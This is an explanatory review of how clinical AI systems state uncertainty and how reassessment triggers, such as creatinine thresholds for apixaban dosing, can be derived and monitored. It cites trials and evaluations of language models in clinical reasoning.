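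√(5.2² + 2.5²) ≈ 5.8%,

which at 1.4 mg/dL is a standard deviation of about 0.08. The cut-off is 0.1 above her result, or 1.25 standard deviations. If the variation follows a normal curve and nothing else is known about her kidneys, the chance that her usual level was already 1.5 or more on the day of the test is about 11%.

The figure is rough. Thöni and colleagues calculate that a further study could plausibly find a variation between 1.8 and 8.6%, which would put the chance between 1 and 21%. Earlier results would narrow that range. If she had been at 1.2 for years, the 1.4 might be a temporary rise or the start of a decline, and a doctor would want to know which. The calculation also leaves out any change in her kidneys over the past five months.

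The European label has an extra rule on creatinine clearance, which would lower her dose if her creatinine were above about 1.39. Based on the same blood test, there is about a 54% chance that her usual level is above that. A single confidence score for "the dose" would hide that the answer is fairly secure under one label but almost as likely to be wrong as right under the other.

A useful statement might therefore be: "5 mg is the US labelled dose on the stored values. There is about a 1 in 10 chance that her usual creatinine was already at the cut-off, and the test is five months old." Another blood test would reduce the doubt, but because both results vary, there is about a 19% chance that it would come back at 1.5 even if her kidneys have not changed. The conditions for reopening the decision have to allow for this variation.

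### What clinicians do with stated uncertainty

A correct probability is of little use if it does not improve decisions. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of whether showing an AI's uncertainty improves decisions. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected each bottle. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw a chart of its uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

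| | Answer alone | Answer with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2 | 86.2 |

The chart seems to have made the pharmacists more cautious about following the AI, which helped when the AI was wrong but led them to reject more good bottles when it was right. Overall, they made slightly more correct decisions with the answer alone (94.2%) than with the chart (93.1%). A pharmacy might still prefer the chart, because a needless second check does less harm than the wrong drug.

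The result that matters most for safety is also the weakest, because each pharmacist saw only two wrong drugs that the AI had approved. The difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is therefore only two decisions out of 30 (23 against 25). The team also lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% to obtain enough errors, and pharmacists might pay less attention to a chart if the AI is almost always right.

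The effect on workload is unclear. Lester and colleagues found that decisions were mostly faster with the uncertainty chart than with the answer alone. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported eye-tracking data from the same experiment in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. They found that pharmacists who saw the chart spent longer looking at the original images, and they warn that additional information can become a burden.

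A low uncertainty score may make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with help from a model that also gave an uncertainty score. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong answers had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts no reason to object. The study had no comparison without scores, so it can't establish whether the scores helped or harmed.

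Explaining the uncertainty may work better than giving a number. ConfiDx is a language model trained to recognize when a patient's data do not meet the criteria for a diagnosis, and to explain what is uncertain. According to *Uncertainty aware LLM enhances explainable diagnosis*, clinicians who used ConfiDx improved by 10.7% at recognizing diagnostic uncertainty and by 26% at explaining it.

Other studies measure how clinicians feel about the advice, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether they use it well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the AI displayed high confidence and 7.69 when it displayed uncertainty. This difference is too small to suggest that they relied on the AI much less when it was uncertain. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty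 quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. Those who also saw the software's uncertainty trusted the outlines more (3.8 versus 3.2 out of 5) and finished about seven seconds sooner. These results are an improvement only if the physicians' trust fell for the outlines that were wrong, which an average over all the scans cannot show.

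## What a reassessment trigger is and how to derive one

A doctor can often act safely on an uncertain recommendation if someone reviews it when better information arrives. A reassessment trigger is a rule, set in advance, for when that review must happen. A usable trigger has six parts. The table shows them for the woman on apixaban, whose creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL was measured five months ago. The threshold comes from the US label, and the other entries are invented because clinicians have to decide those themselves.

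| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Premise: a fact that the recommendation depends on | Her creatinine is below 1.5 mg/dL |
| Condition: something a person or program can observe | A laboratory result of 1.5 mg/dL or more |
| Deadline | A new result within two weeks |
| Action due | Repeat the test to confirm it, then apply the dose rule again |
| Person responsible | The doctor who prescribed the apixaban |
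| Fallback if no result arrives | A nurse phones her to arrange the test, and she keeps taking the drug |

The fallback needs as much thought as the condition. Cancelling the apixaban prescription when the test is overdue could harm the patient, because the FDA label has a boxed warning that stopping the drug early increases the risk of clots.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans for missing information in a harder case. A 68-year-old on continuous oxygen had suspected recurrent lung cancer, and radiotherapy could have caused permanent lung damage. The program listed the checks to make first, including a biopsy and an assessment of how much treatment the lungs could tolerate. The plan was to go ahead with local treatment if the checks supported it and switch to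 palliative care if they ruled it out. If the results were inconclusive, the plan was to keep the more conservative option, delay any stronger treatment and reassess.

"Monitor closely" has none of the six parts of a trigger. "Follow up as needed" implies an action but doesn't define the need. "Check creatinine regularly" specifies a test but not the result that would matter. One way to test a trigger is to ask whether a colleague who has never met the patient could tell from the chart, on any given day, whether the condition has occurred and who has to act.

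Ordinary spoken advice can meet most of this standard. A GP who tells a patient to come back if the symptoms are no better in two weeks has given a condition, a deadline, an action and a person responsible. Such advice is often vaguer. In *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019) found 390 pieces of it in 318 recorded UK consultations. Of these pieces of advice, 53% were generic ("any problems") and 78% had no timescale.

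### Alerts, appointments and model monitoring

A reassessment trigger applies to one recommendation for one patient, unlike a general alert such as "apixaban can cause bleeding", which applies to everyone who takes the drug. The trigger identifies the premise that may have failed, so a doctor who receives it knows which decision to reopen.

A scheduled review takes place regardless of what has happened in the meantime. Edwards and colleagues make the same distinction in their coding, where "follow-up" means an unconditional future review, referral or investigation, and safety-netting advice is always conditional. If the woman's next appointment is in six months, it will come two months after the birthday when her dose should be halved. The appointment is still worth keeping because the doctor may notice something that nobody thought to list as a trigger.

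Model monitoring measures how a system performs across many patients. It could show excellent results while this woman takes the wrong dose, because the recommendation was correct when the system made it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, propose predefined triggers at the system level too. A hospital would review its use of a system when the model, supplier, data, patient population or workflow changed materially, and a named person outside the team that runs the system could demand the review. This review would decide whether the hospital should keep using the system, but somebody would still have to find the individual patients whose recommendations need reassessment.

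### Seven kinds of trigger

| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| A value crosses a threshold | Creatinine reaches 1.5 mg/dL |
| An event occurs | A doctor prescribes ritonavir |
| Time passes | The patient turns 80 |
| An expected result is missing | Two weeks after an urgent cancer referral, the patient has heard nothing |
| Treatment fails to work | A newborn's jaundice barely improves under light treatment |
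| The guideline changes | The FDA revises the dosing section of the label |
| The model changes, or someone finds a fault in it | The supplier reports that one version misread weights recorded in pounds |

Cancer teams grade each side effect of treatment on a standard severity scale, and certain grades serve as thresholds for pausing, reducing or delaying the drug. Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, reviewed 19 studies of language models used to look for these side effects in clinical notes. None directly tested whether the grade led to the right action, so the evidence covers only the condition, not the action that should follow.

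Some triggers have to fire before the event they concern. Under the US label, patients should stop apixaban at least 48 hours before an operation with a moderate or high risk of significant bleeding, and at least 24 hours before one with a low risk. The trigger's condition therefore has to be that an operation is booked, because by the time of the operation it would be too late to stop the drug on schedule.

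Missing results are hard for software to detect because no new data arrive to trigger a check. The program needs a record of which results are due and when. One way is to keep a list that pairs each drug with the tests it requires, such as warfarin with the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The program can then search for patients who take the drug and have no recent result. Relying on patients to notice a missing result is risky because many assume that no news is good news.

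### Safety-netting and the antibiotic review

General practitioners have long used conditional plans because they often see patients too early for a firm diagnosis. Roger Neighbour, a British GP, named this practice safety-netting in 1987. He wanted doctors to ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022, *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*). The answers supply a premise, a condition and an action, but not a deadline or the person responsible.

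Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents and concluded that good advice makes clear when the patient should worry, gives time frames for concern and explains the reasons. They also want doctors to record the advice in enough detail for a colleague to take over. The explanation matters because patients who understand why the doctor is unsure feel more confident about coming back.

Hospitals do something similar with antibiotics. A doctor may have to start treatment before knowing which organism is responsible, or whether the patient has a bacterial infection at all. *Interventions to optimize antimicrobial stewardship* describes a review 24 to 72 hours after the prescription. In the UK, the review usually takes place after 48 to 72 hours. The delay gives laboratory results time to arrive and lets the doctor see how the patient responds.

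The review must also end in a decision. The *‘Start smart then focus’ secondary care prescriber’s checklist*, published by the UK government, gives five options: stop the antibiotic, change it, refer the patient to a service that can continue treatment outside the ward, extend the course, or switch from a drip to tablets. A doctor who extends the course must record the next review date or a stop date. Each extension therefore sets a new trigger, which makes it harder for a course to continue just because nobody cancelled it.

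### Truth maintenance and Asbru

Computer scientists met the same problem in programs that draw conclusions from facts that may later change. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stores each belief with the reasons for it. A reason can require some beliefs to be present and others to be absent. For example, "5 mg is the right dose" might require the presence of "she has atrial fibrillation" and "she meets fewer than two criteria", and the absence of "she takes ketoconazole". When someone records a ketoconazole prescription, that reason is no longer valid. Unless the belief about the dose has another valid reason, the program withdraws it and anything that depends on it, such as the number of tablets to dispense.

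Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance". The program checks whether the stated reasons for a belief still hold, but a belief with good reasons can be false. Withdrawing "5 mg" does not establish that 2.5 mg is right. If another clinic prescribed the ketoconazole and nobody entered it in the record, the program will keep treating the drug as absent.

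This kind of program reacts only when someone enters a change. A creatinine of 1.4 stays 1.4 in the record however old it gets, so the program also needs a way to track time. Asbru, a computer language for clinical guidelines, provides one. *The Asgaard Project* (Shahar, Miksch and Johnson, 1998) describes guidelines written as plans with up to six kinds of condition. Two determine whether a plan can start, and the others suspend it, abort it, reactivate it or mark it as complete. The person writing the plan can set how long a condition must last and how often the program should check it.

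Their example is a plan for diabetes in pregnancy that combines glucose monitoring, dietary management and a watch for signs that the patient needs insulin. The program checks these conditions every 24 hours:

- suspend the plan if blood glucose has been high for at least four days;
- reactivate it when glucose is normal or only slightly high;
- abort it if diet cannot control the glucose and the patient needs insulin;
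- complete it when the baby is born.

Requiring four days of high glucose prevents one bad reading from interrupting the plan. The plan aims to avoid high glucose lasting longer than seven days, so suspension on the fourth day leaves time to act.

Asbru plans can also include the aim behind an action. Shahar and colleagues imagine a patient with diabetes whose glucose is high at bedtime for the second time in a week. The guideline calls for more insulin before dinner, but the doctor advises eating less carbohydrate at dinner. Software that compared only the actions would flag the doctor's plan, but it could accept the plan if it also had the guideline's aim, which is to avoid more than two high readings a week. Reassessment triggers need the same flexibility, because a clinician may deal with a failed premise in a way that the system did not suggest.

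### A procedure for deriving triggers

Someone who writes triggers from memory will probably miss the less obvious ones. A more systematic method is to change the premises and see which changes alter the recommendation.

1. List the premises, including things that must be absent, such as an interacting drug.
2. Choose a period, such as the next 12 months, and estimate how far each premise could plausibly change in that time.
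3. Work out the recommendation again with each change, first alone and then in pairs.
4. Keep the changes that alter the recommendation.
5. Give each one an observable condition, a deadline, an action, a responsible person and a fallback.

The fourth step keeps the list short. A change that does not affect the recommendation does not need a trigger, even if it is medically interesting.

For apixaban, the third step is simple arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of dose-reduction criteria that the patient meets:

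*N* = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The dose is 5 mg twice daily if *N* is 0 or 1, and 2.5 mg twice daily if *N* is 2 or 3. The woman meets only the weight criterion, so *N* is 1. The next table changes one premise at a time. The ranges for weight and creatinine are illustrative, and a clinician who knew her would choose better ones.

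| Premise | Plausible change in 12 months | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Age 79 years 8 months | Reaches 80 years 8 months | 2.5 mg from her 80th birthday |
| Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL | Between 1.2 and 1.7 | 2.5 mg at 1.5 or above |
| Weight 58 kg | Between 54 and 62 | None |
| No interacting drug | Starts ketoconazole | 2.5 mg |
| No operation planned | A surgeon books one | A pause beforehand |
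| US label of April 2025 | A new revision | Unknown until someone reads it |

The birthday trigger is the easiest to handle because the program can calculate the date on the day of the prescription and needs no new data. The creatinine trigger depends on someone ordering a test. A single result of 1.5 may be due to chance, so the trigger should prompt a repeat test before any change in dose.

Her weight can affect the dose if another premise changes too. Today the dose is 5 mg whether she weighs 54 kg or 62 kg, so a person who changed one premise at a time would wrongly drop weight from the list.

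| Age and creatinine | Weight 60 kg or less | Weight above 60 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80, creatinine below 1.5 | 5 mg (today) | 5 mg |
| Under 80, creatinine 1.5 or more | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| 80 or over, creatinine below 1.5 | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| 80 or over, creatinine 1.5 or more | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |

If she gains a little over 2 kg, the rule halves her dose only if she is 80 and her creatinine has reached 1.5. An automatic switch to 2.5 mg on her 80th birthday could therefore give her too little of the drug. The action due that day should be to weigh her, check her creatinine and apply the rule again.

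The list of triggers also goes out of date when one of them leads to a new dose, so whoever changes the dose has to repeat the procedure. Suppose she turns 80, still weighs 58 kg and changes to 2.5 mg. A rise in creatinine to 1.5 would no longer affect her dose, because she already meets two criteria, but a weight above 60 kg would now return her to 5 mg as long as her creatinine stayed below 1.5. The interaction with ketoconazole remains on the list, but the action is different, because the label recommends halving a 5 mg dose and advises against combining the drugs for patients already on 2.5 mg.

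This works well because the label contains an exact rule. When a language model produces the recommendation, the third step requires a replay for each changed input. Six premises form 15 pairs and 30 premises form 435, so the number of replays in a full search grows quickly. The model may also give different answers to identical input, so a changed recommendation could be noise. Developers would have to repeat each replay, or derive the triggers from the guideline and use the model only to read the chart.

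### From evidence links to working triggers

Evidence links let a computer do much of the monitoring. If the 5 mg recommendation links to her creatinine entry, a program can find it when a new creatinine result arrives and compare the result with the threshold. Without the link, the program would have to recheck everything in her file after every test, or a person would have to notice the connection.

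The same method works for medical evidence. The list of major changes in the April 2025 Eliquis label includes section 2.6, on interacting drugs, but not section 2.1, on the usual adult doses. A program could use this list to flag recommendations that link to section 2.6 but not those that link only to section 2.1. If recommendations linked to the label as a whole, the program would flag every patient on the drug. Comparing the old and new text would be safer than using the list, which omits minor changes.

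Links are only a starting point for the list of premises, though. The four-part apixaban recommendation has no link to the woman's drug list, so a program that derived triggers from the recommendation's links alone would miss a prescription of ritonavir.

Thresholds need units. The UK product information from the MHRA, the country's medicines regulator, gives the creatinine threshold as 1.5 mg/dL and as 133 micromoles per litre, the unit British laboratories use. Her 1.4 mg/dL is about 124 micromoles per litre. If a program stored the condition as "1.5 or more" and received her result as 124, it would report a dangerous rise even though her kidney function had not changed.

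Conditions are harder to detect in free text than in laboratory results. In one comparison that Zitu and colleagues describe, a language model found about 95% of the side effects it was looking for, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. A pharmacist could use such a tool to decide which notes to read, but if its flags went directly to a busy doctor as triggers, about 17 in 20 would be wrong.

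Ordinary code should handle dates, because an error of one year could change the dose for a woman about to turn 80. In tests on synthetic patients, one experimental system that drafts care plans initially left this work to a language model. The model gave a patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another, and described the same gap since a laboratory test as "11 weeks" and "76 days". The developers wrote a short function to calculate ages, but at first no other part of the system used it. Once they connected it, the age was the same every time.

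That system also sorts laboratory results by age, as current (up to 48 hours), recent (up to 7 days), stale (up to 30 days) or profoundly stale. A single scale for every test is easy to program but ignores how fast each value changes. It would class the woman's creatinine as profoundly stale even if her kidney function had been stable for years. It would also class a haemoglobin result as current if it was taken that morning, even if the patient had since had a transfusion.

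Shahar and colleagues handle this problem in a separate module, which requires an estimate of how long each kind of value is likely to persist without a new measurement. To detect outdated data, a system therefore needs a time limit for each kind of result and a list of events that make the result obsolete sooner. For creatinine, these events might include dehydration, a new drug that affects the kidneys, or hospital admission.

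### Changes that nobody foresaw

The procedure can only vary premises that someone has listed. Suppose the woman's daughter sorts her tablets into a weekly box, then moves away, and the woman begins to miss doses. Her age, weight, creatinine and drug list are as expected, and no trigger comes due, but she has lost much of her protection against a stroke. The label's dose rule doesn't mention who sorts the tablets, so neither a program nor a doctor working from that rule would have listed it.

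Adding more triggers helps only with problems people can anticipate, and each addition can worsen alert fatigue. Vaguer safeguards are still useful. A scheduled review gives the doctor a chance to ask how the patient is managing, and "come back if anything worries you" covers events that no list contains, though it would fail as a trigger. That advice works better if the patient knows why she takes the drug, because she can then recognize missed doses as a reason to call.

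## Whether reassessment triggers get written, noticed and acted on

A trigger protects a patient only if someone writes it into the plan, a person or program detects when its condition occurs, the warning reaches whoever is responsible, and that person acts. Doctors often omit triggers or leave them incomplete. More than half of the simulated handoffs that Huber and colleagues recorded in Geneva contained no contingency, and most of the safety-netting advice that Edwards and colleagues found in UK consultations gave no timescale. Software could help by proposing conditions for the doctor to keep, edit or delete.

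### A test with 250 physicians

The most direct test of this idea is the lung cancer study by Wang and colleagues, whose program is called MedGPT Clinical Explorer. Twenty chief physicians from 15 institutions and six specialties first wrote references for 40 unpublished hospital cases, without seeing the program's output. They set six requirements per case, 240 in all, covering the clinical problem and goals, the information that could change the decision, the treatment options, the safety limits, and the arrangements for reassessment.

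Then 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote plans for nine different cases, which produced 2,250 plans. For three cases they had only the case summary. For another three they also had reference material that GPT-5.4 had compiled from the program's knowledge base, and for the last three they had the program's own report. Three language models scored every plan three times, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each requirement. The total score is

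100 × Σ(*w* × *r*) ÷ (2 × Σ*w*),

where *r* is the points for a requirement and *w* is its weight, which was 2 for reassessment and 3 for everything else. A plan that half met every requirement would score 50.

Plans averaged 53.40 points unaided, 61.05 with retrieval and 66.27 with the program. The program's advantage was 12.87 points over unaided plans (95% confidence interval 11.18 to 14.55) and 5.22 points over retrieval (3.52 to 6.93). More than half of the improvement came from good reference material, which a hospital could provide without any conditional planning. The gains also varied widely between parts of the plan.

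| Part of the plan | Gain over unaided plans | Gain over retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment options and their conditions | 20.64 | 8.59 |
| Clinical problem and goals | 13.10 | 4.37 |
| Safety limits | 12.42 | 4.72 |
| Information that could change the decision | 8.59 | 4.88 |
| Reassessment and governance | 4.14 | 3.47 |

The program helped physicians most with statements such as "give this treatment only if the lungs can tolerate it" and least with plans for reassessment. One reason is that physicians already did fairly well at reassessment, averaging about 65 points without help, compared with 34 for treatment options. But physicians who had the program's report still averaged 69 for reassessment, below the 77 the program scored when it wrote a short plan in the same format. The study did not record which suggestions physicians read, adopted or rejected, so they may have overlooked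 some and disagreed with others.

The score is a rough measure of whether a plan contains good triggers. To test it, the researchers deleted relevant content from 36 plans and scored them again. The average score fell by only 0.66 points, and 15 of the 36 plans scored higher than before. In the nine plans that lost reassessment content, the reassessment score fell by 1.85 points, but the confidence interval included zero. The score correlated with two surgeons' judgements of whether a whole plan was fit for clinical discussion (0.67), so it measures something clinicians value. It is much less certain that a four-point gain for reassessment means the plans contained better triggers.

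### Three branches for one patient

A physician received the program's plan for the 68-year-old on continuous oxygen with suspected recurrent lung cancer. In this archived run, the program compared five strategies using 42 items of linked evidence and ranked conservative local radiotherapy first. The plan rested on three premises: that the cancer had returned, that it had not spread too far for local treatment, and that the patient's lungs could tolerate the radiation. The program linked each premise to a check and specified how to respond to the result. If the result supported the premise, the physician would advance local treatment. If it refuted the premise, the physician would change to palliative or supportive care. If it left the question unresolved, the physician would keep the conservative option and reassess.

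The third branch matters because a biopsy can be inconclusive or too risky. With only the first two branches, a doctor might treat the lack of an answer as a "no" and give up on local treatment too early. The program's instructions distinguished insufficient evidence from refutation.

For each check in these branches, the program recorded the option it concerned, its purpose, its place in the sequence and the action for each result. A usable trigger also needs a deadline and a responsible person, which Wang and colleagues do not list among those items. A clinical team would have to add both before anyone could notice that a biopsy was overdue.

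### Whether the branches connect correctly

A plan can mention every required item and still connect them wrongly, for example by making a treatment depend on a test that comes after it. Wang and colleagues therefore had the three language models check whether 40 full reports correctly connected the options, their premises, the missing information, the checks and the next actions. One model rated all the connections complete in 30 reports, another in 36 and the third in all 40. In 12 reports, at least one model flagged a conflict, a wrong connection or an omission.

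Nearly every check had an action for all three results, and all three models judged the reassessment and fallback arrangements complete in every report. The disagreements were mostly about whether an action followed from its premise and whether a check applied to the right treatment. Those questions require more clinical judgement than filling in an action for each result.

In a harder test, the team made two versions of each of 16 cases with altered patients, giving 48 scenarios including the originals. They wrote six requirements for each scenario before seeing the program's response. The table shows how many scenarios met all six, how many needed a clinician's review and how many had a clear gap.

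| Version of the case | Scenarios | All six met | Needs review | Clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Different safety constraint | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Different key information | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Different treatment sequence | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Different reassessment or governance needs | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The program failed all eight scenarios that changed the reassessment needs. This is a warning sign but not an error rate, because a single doubtful requirement was enough to fail a scenario. Across all scenarios, the program met 228 of the 288 requirements. It also did poorly on the original cases, and the team could not confirm that the original and altered versions had run with identical settings. The judges' verdicts were also uncertain. Two physicians agreed with each other on 67% of the requirements, and each agreed with the language models' majority verdict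 on only 40%.

The whole study took place offline, using fixed case summaries. Nobody ordered the biopsies, waited for results or treated a patient according to these plans, so the study provides no evidence about patient outcomes. All the cases had already been used in developing or evaluating the program. Nine of the study's authors work for Medlinker, the company that developed the program, and one of them helped analyse the data and draft the paper. Clinicians from outside the company developed the scoring strategy and carried out the blinded assessments.

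Other language models often omit follow-up unless specifically asked for it. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat. At the follow-up stage, which includes planning surveillance after treatment, the rate of omitted decisions was 30.4%. Open-ended requests made the decisions worse in all 30 models. Checklist-like prompts improved them, but the answers contained more claims that the record did not support and broke more safety rules. A hospital that adds "list the reassessment triggers" to a prompt should therefore expect more triggers, including some that do not fit the patient.

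### Whether models revise when the findings change

When a trigger comes due, a clinician may ask the system for a new recommendation, which is useful only if it reflects the new findings and not just the old answer. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this on the stored records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, a language model estimated each patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous estimate added.

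The previous estimate increased the main model's error in 46% of 4,580 later assessments, reduced it in 30% and made no difference in the rest. It also raised average error in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested. The main model's results were similar when it predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

Those results don't show whether the old estimate or the patient's changing condition was responsible. To separate the two, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous estimate given to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points on average. A wrong first estimate could therefore influence later ones even when nothing about the patient supported it.

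The main model also responded more to worsening measurements than to improving ones. When the researchers made the breathing measurements much worse, its estimate rose by 45 points on average, but an equally large improvement lowered it by only 26. This was partly because many estimates were already low and had little room to fall, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Many triggers are meant to prompt a reduction in treatment as a patient recovers, and a system with this tendency could be slow to recommend one.

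A warning in the prompt that the earlier answer might be wrong or outdated made the model follow it slightly less, but average error increased. A filter worked better. It kept the estimate that used the earlier answer only if that answer had moved the estimate in the same direction as a clear change in the patient's measurements. Among changes that affected accuracy, the harmful share fell from 60% to 47%, but the filter kept only 5.6% of the estimates. A simpler precaution would be to run the model on the current record without the earlier answer, then have ordinary software compare the new answer with the earlier one.

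The models in this study were small and barely better than chance at the task, even without their earlier answers. Larger models vary widely in how often they correct early errors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds, with new results available in each round. By the last round, the models had corrected 34.4% of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

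About half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round were no longer fully correct in the third. The models usually still had the right disease, but the third round required an exact subtype based on genetic results, and they often failed to give one. Many had not requested those results. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third.

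Early answers can also influence which information a model looks for. In simulated consultations, *CLIMB* (2026) followed four models acting as doctors for patients who had more than one condition. The first diagnosis started 8 points ahead of an equally severe second one, and by the end of the questioning the gap was 16 points. A separate model call made these estimates from the transcript without seeing the doctor's hypotheses, so the gap widened because of the questions the doctor had chosen. In 46% of the consultations, the doctor stopped before the second diagnosis had appeared. A trigger based on a question the model never asks will never be met, so clinicians need some triggers that do not depend on the model's first diagnosis.

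Medical educators use script concordance tests to assess how people revise a diagnostic judgment when they get new information. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds one new finding, and asks how far the finding should raise or lower the likelihood of that diagnosis. Answers earn credit for agreeing with a panel of experts. *ER-Reason* (2025) contains such questions based on real emergency department notes, with answers from -2 to +2. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, even models designed for reasoning scored much lower on script concordance tests than on multiple-choice exams, and their answers were systematically overconfident.

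The right system can still do stepwise diagnosis well. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a test in which the doctor or program receives a finding only after asking for it. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly, and Microsoft's system MAI-DxO did better at lower cost. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. These results are good evidence that a program can collect findings in a sensible order, but they count final diagnoses and do not measure how the program handles an earlier recommendation that has since become wrong.

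### Predicting that nothing will change

Most patients' conditions stay the same from one visit to the next, so a system can look accurate while missing the changes that triggers are meant to catch. Cedar, the diabetes program, mostly predicted that a child's latest known state would continue, and its errors were concentrated among children whose state changed.

*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that assumption works. Its program uses data such as sleep, movement and phone use to predict how psychiatric symptoms will develop between visits. The program's balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight, was 0.673, compared with 0.672 for a rule that repeated the patient's last state.

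Although their overall scores were almost equal, the program detected 40% of the patients who went from low to high symptoms, while the simple rule cannot detect any deterioration. The program must therefore also have been wrong about some patients whose state had not changed. To judge a system that monitors for triggers, a hospital needs to know how many real changes the system detects and how many false alarms it raises for each one.

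Medical evidence changes too. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests models on 1,709 revised recommendations, and distinguishes finding or recognizing an update from changing the advice to match it. A trigger that only loads the new guideline into the system may therefore leave an outdated recommendation in place. Someone has to check that the advice has changed for the patients the revision affects.

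### Triggers in ordinary care

Hospitals have much longer experience with reviews and warnings that do not come from AI, and the antibiotic review is a close parallel. Llewelyn, Budgell and colleagues (2023), in *Antibiotic review kit for hospitals (ARK-Hospital)*, tested a package to strengthen these reviews in 39 UK hospital organizations, which introduced it at different times in random order. The package included a decision aid for prescribers, online training, audits with feedback and a leaflet for patients.

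Antibiotic use among acute medical patients fell by an estimated 4.8% a year, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 9.1%. The effects on deaths were weak and inconsistent, which the researchers thought was probably due to the COVID-19 pandemic. The trial is good evidence that an organized review can change treatment in practice. But the hospitals introduced the review date, training and feedback together, so the trial can't show how much the review date would have achieved without the other two.

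Test results are a less encouraging case. *Failure to follow-up test results for ambulatory patients* (Callen, Westbrook and colleagues, 2012) combined 19 studies of patients outside hospital wards. The share of results without follow-up ranged from 6.8% (about one in 15) to 62% for laboratory tests, and from 1% to 35.7% for scans. Some of this variation arose because the studies defined follow-up differently and covered different kinds of results.

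An electronic alert does not ensure that a clinician acts on it. In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans in a US health system for veterans. Clinicians failed to acknowledge 18.1% of the alerts, and 7.7% of the abnormal scans had no timely follow-up after four weeks. Scans lacked timely follow-up almost as often when a clinician had acknowledged the alert (7.3%) as when nobody had (9.7%). Most of the scans without timely follow-up therefore had an acknowledged alert.

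Sending the alert to two clinicians instead of one roughly doubled the odds of a failure, probably because each could assume the other would deal with it. This supports naming one responsible person in each trigger. The system also needs to record whether that person repeated the test or changed the treatment, not just whether they opened the message.

Clinicians also dismiss many of the warnings they see. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. An override can be reasonable, for example when a doctor already knows about an interaction and has planned extra blood tests. But a doctor with alert fatigue will sometimes dismiss a warning that matters. Reassessment triggers should be more relevant than general drug alerts, but that advantage disappears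 if a system produces too many of them.

### A calculation of alert load

The number of alerts a year is the number of patients, multiplied by the triggers per patient and by how many times a year each trigger comes due. In this invented example, one doctor has 1,000 patients and works 240 days a year. With the short list, each patient has three triggers, and 30% of the alerts should change care. The long list adds 12 less relevant triggers per patient, and only 2% of the alerts from those 12 should change care.

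| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers per patient | 3 | 15 |
| Times each trigger comes due in a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alerts a year | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Alerts per working day | 5 | 25 |
| Alerts that should change care | 360 (30%) | 456 (7.6%) |
| Share of alerts that the doctor considers properly | 90% | 50% |
| Important alerts that the doctor considers properly | 324 | 228 |

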